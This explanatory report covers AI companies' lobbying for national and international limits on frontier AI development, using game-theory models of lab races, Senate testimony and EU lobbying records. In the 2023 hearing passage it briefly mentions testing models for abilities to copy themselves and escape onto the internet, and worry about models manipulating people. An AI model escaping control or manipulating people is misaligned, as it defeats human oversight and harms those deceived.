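# Lobbying by AI developers for government-led international coordination on frontier AI

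## What this lobbying is and why a company would ask to be slowed down

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that build them. Since 2023 some of these companies have lobbied governments to coordinate limits on how fast the technology advances. The limits would bind the company asking for them as well as its rivals at home and abroad. This report does not cover AI companies' requests for subsidies or lighter rules, which other industries also make.

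The same names recur throughout:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Sam Altman is its chief executive.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Dario Amodei is its chief executive.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory. Demis Hassabis co-founded it.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also build frontier models.
- Nvidia, under Jensen Huang, designs the chips that most of these companies train on.
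- METR is a research organisation that tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims.
- The White House can issue executive orders and strike voluntary deals with companies, but only Congress can pass a national law.
- The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law.
- The European Commission proposes EU legislation.
- The British government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, in 2023.
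- The Chinese government would have to agree to any limit that reached Chinese labs.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting development. A pause is a temporary halt to training or releasing models above some level of capability. The people asking to be slowed down care about the difference, but they have not always favored only one of the two. In Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asking for pacing.

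### The worry behind the 2026 requests

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors. Favaro and Clark use the term only for the end point, when a system designs and develops its successor entirely by itself, and they write that Anthropic is not there yet. They give evidence of progress toward it. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic also regularly runs a test in which a model rewrites a small training program to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Humans still did most of the work of choosing which problems to pursue.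 These figures are Anthropic's measurements of its own product, and Favaro and Clark concede that one of the most striking, an eightfold rise in code per engineer, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. It gives this as a main reason for slowing down, because the process could move faster than people can understand and control the results. If the best model helps to build the next one, a small lead over competitors can also grow, so a lab that slows down alone has more to lose.

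### Three requests that are easy to confuse

A company can ask for **rules in one country**. Amodei's November essay, for example, outlines US legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators (outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a company's models, training and safety work), a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Such a law would bind Anthropic's American rivals but not a lab in Beijing.

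An **international agreement** is a much larger request. Favaro and Clark wrote that a meaningful slowdown would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with each able to check on the others. It would also need settled rules on what triggers the halt, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The case for international coordination predates the present alarm. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose contributors included Google DeepMind and OpenAI staff, argued that national regulation may fail even inside the country that passes it, because people can use AI products across borders and the effects of accidents and misuse cross borders too. The paper also noted that opponents of regulation were already appealing to national competitiveness.

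The most modest request is for **tools that would make a later agreement possible**, especially tools for verification, which means checking whether a party is keeping an agreement without relying on its word. In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Reporters soon blurred this distinction. For example, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the signatories as urging Washington to back an international framework "capable of throttling AI development", which sounds much closer to a treaty.

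People who agree that AI should slow down can still disagree sharply over which of these to ask for. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected that Amodei seemed to think American rules could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary.

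### The means of influence

Testimony puts a request on the public record, and Amodei still cites his July 2023 testimony to a Senate committee as early advocacy for regulation. Public essays reach officials and competitors at the same time. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Altman and Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal within days. Employee letters suggest to officials that the concern is widespread among technical staff. Private meetings are less visible to the public, though Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Draft bills save legislators work and let the company choose the wording. Anthropic released a legislative proposal on model testing together with Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Campaign money helps candidates who favour a company's position or hurts those who do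 not. A company can also take unilateral steps, trying to show good faith by accepting some of the burden before any law requires it.

These routes overlap. Altman also said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording of the employees' letter, according to Axios, so the letter was partly a company's work. People on the other side of the argument use the same routes. Huang, who has opposed Amodei all year over China and open-source AI, was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, after closed-door briefings with two House committees (Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*).

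Anthropic's own steps give a rough idea of how much a company will do alone. In November it adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law, which would bind everyone. Parekh also pointed out the difference between the two waits.

### A race between two labs

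A small example shows why a company might want a limit and still refuse to adopt it alone. Two labs each choose to go slowly or to race. The first number in each cell is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's.

| | Lab B goes slowly | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A goes slowly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two AI labs face a prisoner's dilemma. If Lab A expects Lab B to go slowly, A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by going slowly, so it races. If A expects B to race, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by going slowly, so it still races. Lab B reasons the same way, so both get 2 when they could have had 3 by going slowly. A promise to go slowly does not help, because each lab still gains by breaking it, and a binding contract between them would conflict with the legal ban on certain agreements between competitors.

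Now suppose a government catches a racing lab with probability *q* and fines it *p*, so that the average fine for racing is *qp*. Against a slow rival, a lab gets 3 by going slowly and 4 − *qp* on average by racing, so going slowly is better once *qp* exceeds 1. Against a racing rival, it gets 0 by going slowly and 2 − *qp* on average by racing, so going slowly is better only once *qp* exceeds 2. Above 2, both labs go slowly whatever they expect the other to do, and neither is fined. Each gets 3, compared with 2 if both had raced without the threat of a fine. That gain is the commercial reason to ask for regulation, and it applies even to a lab that cares only about its own payoff.

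When the expected fine, *qp*, is between 1 and 2, the outcome depends on whether the labs trust each other, because both going slowly and both racing are stable. If a lab thinks its rival will go slowly with probability *s*, going slowly is worth 3*s* and racing is worth 4*s* + 2(1 − *s*) − *qp*, so going slowly is better when *s* is greater than 2 − *qp*. With a fine of 10 and a 15% chance of paying it, *qp* is 1.5, and going slowly is better for a lab only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the chance of paying rises to 25%, *qp* is 2.5, and going slowly is better whatever the rival does.

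Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analyzed much of this at OpenAI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), seven years before the pacing letter. They listed five conditions that help companies cooperate. Four correspond to cells of the table: large gains from mutual restraint (which raise the 3), small losses for a lab that holds back alone (which raise the 0), little advantage from exploiting a rival's restraint (which lowers the 4), and heavy losses when everybody races (which lower the 2). The fifth is trust. They also said that being first may be worth less than companies suppose, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research. If so, the 4 is too high and the dilemma is milder.

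Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled the same idea with three labs and asked how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated danger of catastrophe before a lab will accept it. Gan measures the danger as cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes, added up over time. A cumulative hazard of 0.12 means a probability of about 11%. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, a month's delay is worth accepting if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083. Of that, 0.0025 reflects impatience, 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 0.075 comes from fear of losing the commercial prize. Racing labs pass through the dangerous period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while the common rule lengthens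 the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. These figures are unreliable as forecasts because the 18 months and the 75% are scenario assumptions borrowed from the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. The argument about incentives is stronger. At the slow pace, every lab would gain by speeding up, so a voluntary pledge would not hold.

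### Adding a foreign lab

Suppose Lab B is now in another country, where the fine does not apply. Racing is still B's best choice in every case, so it races, and only Lab A faces the fine. If *qp* is 2.5, A goes slowly and gets 0 while B gets 4. If *qp* is 1.5, A races and the expected fine reduces its payoff to 0.5. Either way, A does worse than the 2 it would get with no rule anywhere. A company that welcomed the fine when it also applied to a domestic rival now has reason to oppose it.

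The request becomes international when Lab A asks for the foreign government to impose a matching fine, which would restore the payoff of 3 for each lab. But the foreign government is also tempted to let its lab keep racing, since that lab gets 4 if it races alone, and Lab A has no reason to believe in a fine that nobody abroad collects. A penalty of 10 with a 5% chance of enforcement is an expected penalty of only 0.5, which is too small to change what a lab does. So a lab that asks for an agreement also asks for verification, which raises *q*. Favaro and Clark think verification is harder for AI than for nuclear arms, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

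Another option is to make racing less rewarding for the foreign lab. Export controls do this by limiting sales of advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to certain countries, and Amodei wants the United States to keep them while it negotiates with China. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, make these controls less effective. Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap in 2026, and Axios gave this as a reason American labs and policymakers feared slowing down alone.

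### What the example leaves out

Real labs are not identical like the two in the table. A lab that is ahead may see a slowdown as a way to keep its lead, while one that is behind may expect the same slowdown to keep it behind. Falling behind is also dangerous in itself, according to *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled two firms that can change speed at any time. In the cautious equilibrium they describe, the leader waits while the follower races until it catches up. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic, the company asking everyone to slow down, was winning. This raises the suspicion of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it covers.

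Labs also disagree about how great the danger is, and this can determine whether they see a dilemma. In the race experiment, two labs that both take the safe course get 59 each over the whole race. Two that both take the unsafe course earn more in each round and get 68 each over the race, multiplied by the chance that they do not lose everything. Two safe labs therefore do better than two unsafe ones only if the risk of ruin is above about 13%. An executive who puts that risk at 2% has no selfish reason to want limits on any lab.

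Enough danger can deter racing, as a fine would. Fudenberg and Koh found that when the risk to the firms' own profits is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint from a level start is not. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing can hold. When the risk is high, racing stops being an equilibrium, even with no government involved. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can build up capabilities in private before its rival notices. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reached a similar result for two states. Each state has one level of feared catastrophe at which it will pause if its rival pauses, and another at which it will pause even if its rival races, much like the two conditions on *qp*. These levels differ between the leading and trailing states, so in some cases the leader pauses while the other state races.

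The fine in the example falls on any lab that races, but a real government might fine a company it dislikes and spare one it favors. Amodei, who proposes letting the US government block dangerous models, also calls for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The table shows why a lab would insist on them. If the government waives the fine for Lab B, Lab A is in the same position as it was with the foreign rival. It goes slowly, gets 0, and would have done better with no rule.

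## OpenAI's 2023 call for an international agency and its lobbying in Brussels

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it, but Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not. Two months later OpenAI called for an international agency that would inspect the most powerful AI projects, much as nuclear inspectors visit reactors. Altman had just spent a month promoting global regulation abroad when TIME reported that OpenAI had also been asking EU officials to soften the draft AI Act, which would cover products the company already sold.

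### Altman's case for licensing

Altman explained his objection to the letter at a Senate subcommittee hearing on May 16. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he thought its framing was wrong. He cared whether a model passed audits and safety tests, and he was not sure what labs were supposed to do once the six months ended. He also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so a pause of that length would apparently have had little effect on its plans. Christina Montgomery of IBM also declined to back a pause and doubted that it was practical. The third witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, had signed the letter but told the senators that he mainly wanted to hold back the mass release of systems until outsiders had reviewed them. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, warned that America's adversaries would not stop. Senator Cory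 Booker pointed out that there was no one to enforce a pause.

When Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three concrete reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any project above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the simpler way to decide which models needed a licence was by the computing power used to train them, though the threshold would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to go by what a model could do, such as help create new biological agents or change people's beliefs. He wanted lighter rules for startups, researchers and open-source developers working below the threshold.

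Earlier in the hearing, Senator Dick Durbin had raised the problem that an American agency would have no authority over models built abroad. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safeguards and inspects facilities for compliance, as a precedent. He thought the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because advanced chips were in limited supply and the US government had power over the companies involved. This argument relied more on American leverage than on agreement between countries. When Senator Lindsey Graham brought up China, Altman said that a world organisation was not necessary as long as some set of controls had global effect.

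Durbin could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them. He, Graham, Booker and Peter Welch supported a federal AI agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Senator Josh Hawley objected that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Blumenthal thought the companies would easily outmanoeuvre a regulator that lacked money and scientists, and he named the IAEA among the bodies whose records included failures. Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping rules.

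### What "Governance of superintelligence" proposed

Six days after the hearing, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published a fuller plan in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). It dealt with systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. The three thought it conceivable that AI would outperform experts in most fields within ten years.

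In its 2023 post, OpenAI called for the leading projects to coordinate and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a joint project that would take in many of the existing efforts, or developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to a certain rate per year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. The second option is a form of pacing, and OpenAI returned to capability limits in 2026. It is also a little surprising from Altman, who had just told senators that he did not want a "calendar clock pause", because a yearly cap also runs on a calendar, although it lets work continue. The post did not specify a rate, a unit of capability or a penalty. Without a unit, nobody could tell whether a lab had broken the cap, so the post only suggested what form a limit might take and was far from offering a rule that a government could adopt.

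OpenAI described the agency in more detail. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Tracking computing power and energy use would help it find these projects. OpenAI expected companies to adopt some of the requirements voluntarily first, individual countries to write them into law next, and the agency to come later. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

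A section headed "What's not in scope" exempted systems below a "significant capability threshold" from this kind of regulation, including licences and audits. The exemption covered the systems that existed then, whose risks the founders considered similar to those of other internet technologies. OpenAI was therefore asking for strict control only of systems it did not yet sell.

In the post, OpenAI also explained why it would not stop. It said the benefits were too large, the cost of building superintelligence was falling each year, and preventing it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might fail anyway. This reasoning also poses a problem for the proposed agency, which would need a good deal of surveillance to find every project above a threshold, a job that gets harder as the cost falls. Ho and colleagues, writing two months later, cited estimates that the computing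 cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance drops about tenfold every two years. An agency that could monitor a handful of giant data centres would struggle if equally powerful projects later fitted into ordinary ones.

### The tour, the extinction statement and Bletchley Park

Altman toured to promote the message, giving talks to sold-out crowds and meeting heads of government. On May 24 he met the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in London, together with Hassabis and Amodei.

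A week later all three signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, as did hundreds of researchers. The statement was a single sentence that ranked reducing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The lab leaders had not signed the March letter, which called on labs to pause for a fixed time. The new statement proposed no particular policy, so people who disagreed about pauses and licences could all sign it. The signatures showed governments that the heads of the leading labs took the danger seriously, but the text gave no guidance on how to respond.

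Hassabis was more specific in an interview with the Guardian that October. He suggested starting with a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. He also hoped for an equivalent of CERN, the European physics laboratory, to do international research on AI safety, and thought there might one day be a counterpart to the IAEA that audited AI systems. An inspection agency was central to OpenAI's plan, but Hassabis saw it as a distant last step, after scientists had established what to inspect for.

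The British government held its summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published their safety policies beforehand at the government's request. Their executives attended alongside ministers, and on the second day the companies agreed with a smaller group of governments that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. The United States and China both signed the summit's general declaration, but China was not in the testing group. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the whole series of AI summits as having two tracks, a large one that includes China and a smaller one for American allies. The testing agreement was voluntary, and although it let governments examine models, it created no licence they could withdraw and set no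 cap on capabilities.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

The EU was meanwhile writing its AI Act, which reserves its heavier duties, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, they worried that the Act would count general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September, two months before the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page White Paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", though people could use it in high-risk ways.

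Perrigo reported both the requests in the White Paper and the text that the European Parliament approved on June 14, 2023, so the two can be compared.

| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Parliament's text, June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Drop an amendment making generative AI high-risk if its output could pass for authentic human work | The amendment is absent |
| Do not class general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | The earlier wording is gone, and "foundation models" have a shorter list of duties |
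| Exempt some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions | A new exemption covers systems that merely assist human decisions |
| Let developers make quick safety updates without a lengthy official assessment first | Perrigo reports no result |

Instead of the first amendment, OpenAI wanted to rely on another part of the Act, which required providers to label AI-generated content and tell users when they were dealing with an AI. Developers of foundation models, which are powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, would have to prevent illegal output, disclose copyrighted training material and assess risks. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had supported creating the foundation model category.

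"They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, after reading the White Paper for TIME. That is fair for three of the four requests. It is harder to know whether OpenAI's lobbying was the cause, because Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Google had lobbied for similar changes, and the documents do not separate one company's influence from another's. Parliament's text was also a negotiating position rather than the finished law. The Act the EU eventually passed puts extra scrutiny on models trained with very large amounts of computing power, as Belfield notes, which is close to the simpler of the two thresholds Altman had described to Ossoff.

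Altman's comments were less diplomatic than the White Paper. During the tour, in May 2023, he told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. He soon backed down, saying the company had no plans to leave and would cooperate.

### Was OpenAI inconsistent?

Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told TIME that OpenAI asks politicians to regulate it and boasts about its safety measures, then says no when somebody proposes making those measures the legal minimum.

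A reasonable reply is that OpenAI opposed rules on present uses and favoured rules on future systems. Much of what the company said in public fits this. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for the approach to AGI. OpenAI made the same distinction in its superintelligence post a week later. Altman also told the senators that people should know when they are talking to an AI, which is roughly the rule the White Paper preferred to a high-risk label. Someone could sensibly want disclosure for GPT-3 and inspections for far more capable systems.

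OpenAI gave a different defence at the time. Its spokesperson told Perrigo that it had commented on the draft at policymakers' request, that the Act had changed substantially since, and that the company had spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities. OpenAI also does not seem to have offered Brussels a deal in which light rules initially would be followed by strict ones later. A Commission source who knew about the June 2022 meeting said the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In Perrigo's account, the White Paper that followed covered GPT-3, the image generator DALL-E 2 and their uses.

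The reply also relies on a clearer distinction between present and future systems than there was. Altman suggested persuasion to Ossoff as one of the abilities that could set a licensing threshold. Earlier in the same hearing, he had called these models' ability to manipulate and persuade one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. If persuasion was already a worry, some of OpenAI's own products might have been near the threshold.

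The two campaigns are hardest to reconcile on who should carry the regulatory burden. In Washington, Altman said that regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that small companies needed more freedom. In Brussels, Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that chose to use AI for high-risk tasks. Those businesses are often smaller than the companies that build the models. OpenAI's argument for keeping GPT-3 out of the high-risk category had a similar implication.

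Cost is a simpler explanation than hypocrisy for OpenAI's two requests. The European duties would soon have been expensive, whereas an agency for superintelligence would cost OpenAI nothing until such systems were near and governments had agreed on terms. A chief executive who sincerely feared superintelligence could have made both requests, and so could one who only wanted to delay regulation. The events of 2023 don't show which motive was at work, because nobody ever presented OpenAI with the strict rule it said it wanted.

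### The case for an atomic agency

Scholars quickly took up the idea. In July 2023, Ho and colleagues assessed four kinds of international institution. Their paper was not wholly independent of OpenAI, since its OpenAI contributors included Miles Brundage, who is also named in the acknowledgements of the superintelligence post. The paper placed oversight options on a scale of intrusiveness. In the least intrusive, countries report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In the middle, an international body checks whether national regulators have adopted and enforced common standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel. The most intrusive is IAEA-style inspection of data centres.

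They saw several obstacles to the stricter versions. International bodies set standards slowly, while AI changes fast. Governments may fear that rivals will cheat in secret, or that inspectors will expose their own secrets to an adversary. Negotiators agreed on verification for chemical weapons but not for biological ones. Deciding which systems the agency should cover is also hard, since models at the frontier one year are widely available the next. That problem weakens the promise that OpenAI's threshold would spare small developers. If the threshold stays fixed, small developers will soon reach it, and if it rises with the frontier, the agency will stop monitoring models that may be just as dangerous as before.

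To encourage countries to join, Ho and colleagues suggested making access to advanced AI or computing power depend on membership. Members could also refuse AI imports from uncertified countries, as states already refuse flights from places without aviation certification. The paper concluded that such a body may be valuable if the dangers are global and technical defences in each country are not enough.

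Belfield was more hopeful. The Pope and the UN Secretary-General had joined the call in 2023 for an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but Belfield thought nobody had put forward a substantive plan, which left the proposal open to attack. Critics said that states did not agree on the danger as they had about nuclear energy in 1957, that software, unlike uranium, is intangible, and that the IAEA had failed. Belfield replied to the first objection that governments already accepted that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing would supply evidence on the rest. Belfield answered the last by saying that most assessments credit the IAEA with success in setting safeguards and catching non-compliance.

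The dispute over software matters most for verification. A finished model is easy to copy, but training one takes a lot of equipment. Belfield expected that by 2030 a frontier training run could use tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Each type of item that nuclear suppliers control is made by between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three. Favaro and Clark's comparison with missile silos supports the opposite view. Belfield's position depends on frontier training staying enormous and concentrated, and the paper concedes that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it.

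The IAEA has to promote nuclear energy as well as police it, which gives countries without nuclear weapons a reason to join, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty backs its inspections. OpenAI described audits and restrictions but did not give its agency a role in sharing AI's benefits or a treaty to enforce. Belfield would add both, including an agreement that only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips.

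### What governments built instead

No government set up the agency in the two years after OpenAI proposed it, and Congress did not create the licensing body that Altman had described. Governments and companies did take smaller steps. An executive order by President Biden in October 2023 required developers to report the largest training runs and share safety test results with the US government, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of their AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models. In May 2024, at the summit after Bletchley, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on what they would do as their models became more dangerous. Belfield saw the network and the summits as the possible beginnings of an international agency, and pointed out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research and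 small power reactors.

By 2025, the global oversight that Altman had urged on the Senate looked like an optimistic goal. Ball (2025) wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that there was "currently no path to achieving it", because relations between the United States and China were too hostile and international institutions of every kind were fraying. Ball also doubted that anyone could enforce worldwide limits on AI without global surveillance, a difficulty OpenAI had raised in 2023 as a reason not to try to stop superintelligence. Altman had also changed his emphasis. When he returned to the Senate in May 2025, the main theme was competition with China, and he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

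## The 2025 turn to competition with China

Within days of returning to the White House in January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded Biden's AI order and commissioned an AI Action Plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials asked for public comments on the plan, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google submitted theirs in March. None of them proposed limiting the pace of frontier AI or making an agreement with China. OpenAI, which had wanted international inspectors two years earlier, asked for relief from American state laws.

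### Amodei's complaint about the Paris summit

The mood had already changed by February, when France hosted the third of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park. Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Washington think tank CSIS took the power plays at the summit as a sign that AI had become a source of geopolitical competition instead of a reason to cooperate.

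Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement that Anthropic published, but he did not object to the competition. He complained first that the summit had paid too little attention to keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian countries, partly by controlling the supply of chips. He also wanted governments to enforce transparency about the safety plans that companies had adopted voluntarily, and to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He wrote that AI with the abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive by 2026 or 2027, so governments had to move faster, but he did not suggest that the companies slow down.

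### What the companies asked the White House for

Anthropic (2025) replied to the White House on March 6, and OpenAI (Lehane, 2025) and Google (2025) sent their submissions a week later. All three endorsed American leadership in AI, but Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* that they did not all want the same policies. They differed most over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same matter.

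| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal preemption** | Protect companies that join a voluntary federal partnership from state rules on frontier model security | No request | Override state laws that affect frontier models |
| **Export controls** | Keep three tiers of countries, but move more into the top tier and drop caps on their computing power | Restrict Nvidia's H20 chip and let fewer chips go abroad without review | "Balanced" controls that burden US cloud companies less |
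| **Government testing** | Voluntary | Keep the AI Safety Institute, and require tests if evidence shows critical security risks | Voluntary, with other countries accepting the home government's results |
| **Energy and permits** | A national transmission programme and faster permits in special zones | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Reform of transmission and permitting |
| **Agreements abroad** | A "Compact for AI" among allies | Anti-smuggling agreements with high-risk countries that want large data centres | Common standards among "aligned countries" |

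The companies agreed most closely about energy. Anthropic expected a single frontier training run to need about 5 gigawatts by 2027, a scale that Belfield had forecast for 2030. On export controls, their positions roughly matched their business interests. Google, which sells cloud computing around the world, complained that Biden's last chip rule disproportionately burdened American cloud providers. Anthropic wanted to tighten the same rule, which let buyers in middle-tier countries order up to about $40 million of advanced chips without review. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers while opening more markets to American companies. By May, Trump had said he would rescind the rule.

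Lehane justified preemption by pointing to the 781 AI bills that American states had introduced that year and arguing that such laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. In 2023 OpenAI had responded to the difficulty of regulating foreign labs by proposing an authority that would cover every country's leading projects, but in 2025 it proposed lifting some American rules instead. Companies would share information about their models with the federal government on a "purely voluntary" basis. In return they would get help with security threats, easier access to government contracts and protection from state legislation such as SB 1047, a California bill on frontier model safety that the governor had vetoed.

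Google's proposal on testing came closest to international oversight. Governments would agree on levels of risk and security measures for the most capable models, each developer would work with its own government on tests, and other countries would accept the results. This could produce some common safety standards, and it would let companies enter foreign markets without further government tests. Google also wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on model development, and the inspection agency that OpenAI had described in 2023 would have been such a checkpoint.

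OpenAI's compact had a different purpose from that agency's. The compact's members would share capital and supply chains, adopt common standards for protecting data centres, and over time form a network to compete with China's own AI infrastructure alliances. The compact might protect a model from theft, but it would not limit how capable the model became.

### Altman's return to the Senate

Altman testified to the Senate again on May 8, 2025, before a committee chaired by Ted Cruz, who wanted light regulation. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Cruz asked how harmful it would be to follow the EU and create a "heavy handed prior approval" process for AI. Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." In 2023 he had asked the Senate for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful models, which is also a kind of prior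 approval. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted the two appearances and noted that a different party was now in power.

Cruz's question was loaded, since few people would defend a process described as heavy-handed, and Altman did not reject all regulation. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He thought some policy was good, but had become "more afraid that it could go too far" as he learned more about how the world works. He also agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. But he was less supportive than the other witnesses of even modest government involvement. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) needed to set standards for AI, the executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft said yes. Altman said it could be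 helpful but that he did not think it was needed.

OpenAI's 2023 position, that present systems needed no licence but the approach to AGI did, does not easily explain the change. In *Testimony of Sam Altman*, his written statement for the new hearing, Altman (2025) told senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during Trump's time in office. By his own account, then, the period that called for licensing had begun or soon would, yet he asked for neither licences nor an international body. His answer to Schatz suggests that he had come to see regulation as riskier than he once had. He may also have judged that this Senate would not create a licensing agency whatever he said.

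### The fight over state laws

Two weeks after the hearing, the House of Representatives passed a bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. The moratorium was much broader than Lehane's proposal, which covered only state rules on frontier model security and only companies that joined the federal partnership.

Amodei opposed the moratorium on state AI laws in a New York Times article in June. He argued that ten years was far too long when AI was changing so quickly, and that without a federal law, the moratorium would leave the country with neither state nor national protection. He wanted Congress to make frontier developers disclose how they test their models and reduce the risks. He objected to overriding state laws without replacing them, so a company could share his view and still prefer a single national standard to fifty different ones. Congress did not enact the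 moratorium.

In July, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended withholding federal AI funding from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but said that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. OpenAI and Google had wanted more, but the plan could not have given them full preemption because only Congress can override state law, as Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote. Anthropic welcomed the plan and said that many of its recommendations reflected the company's own submission, but it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards.

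The government kept the testing institute that Anthropic had wanted to preserve, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 the centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

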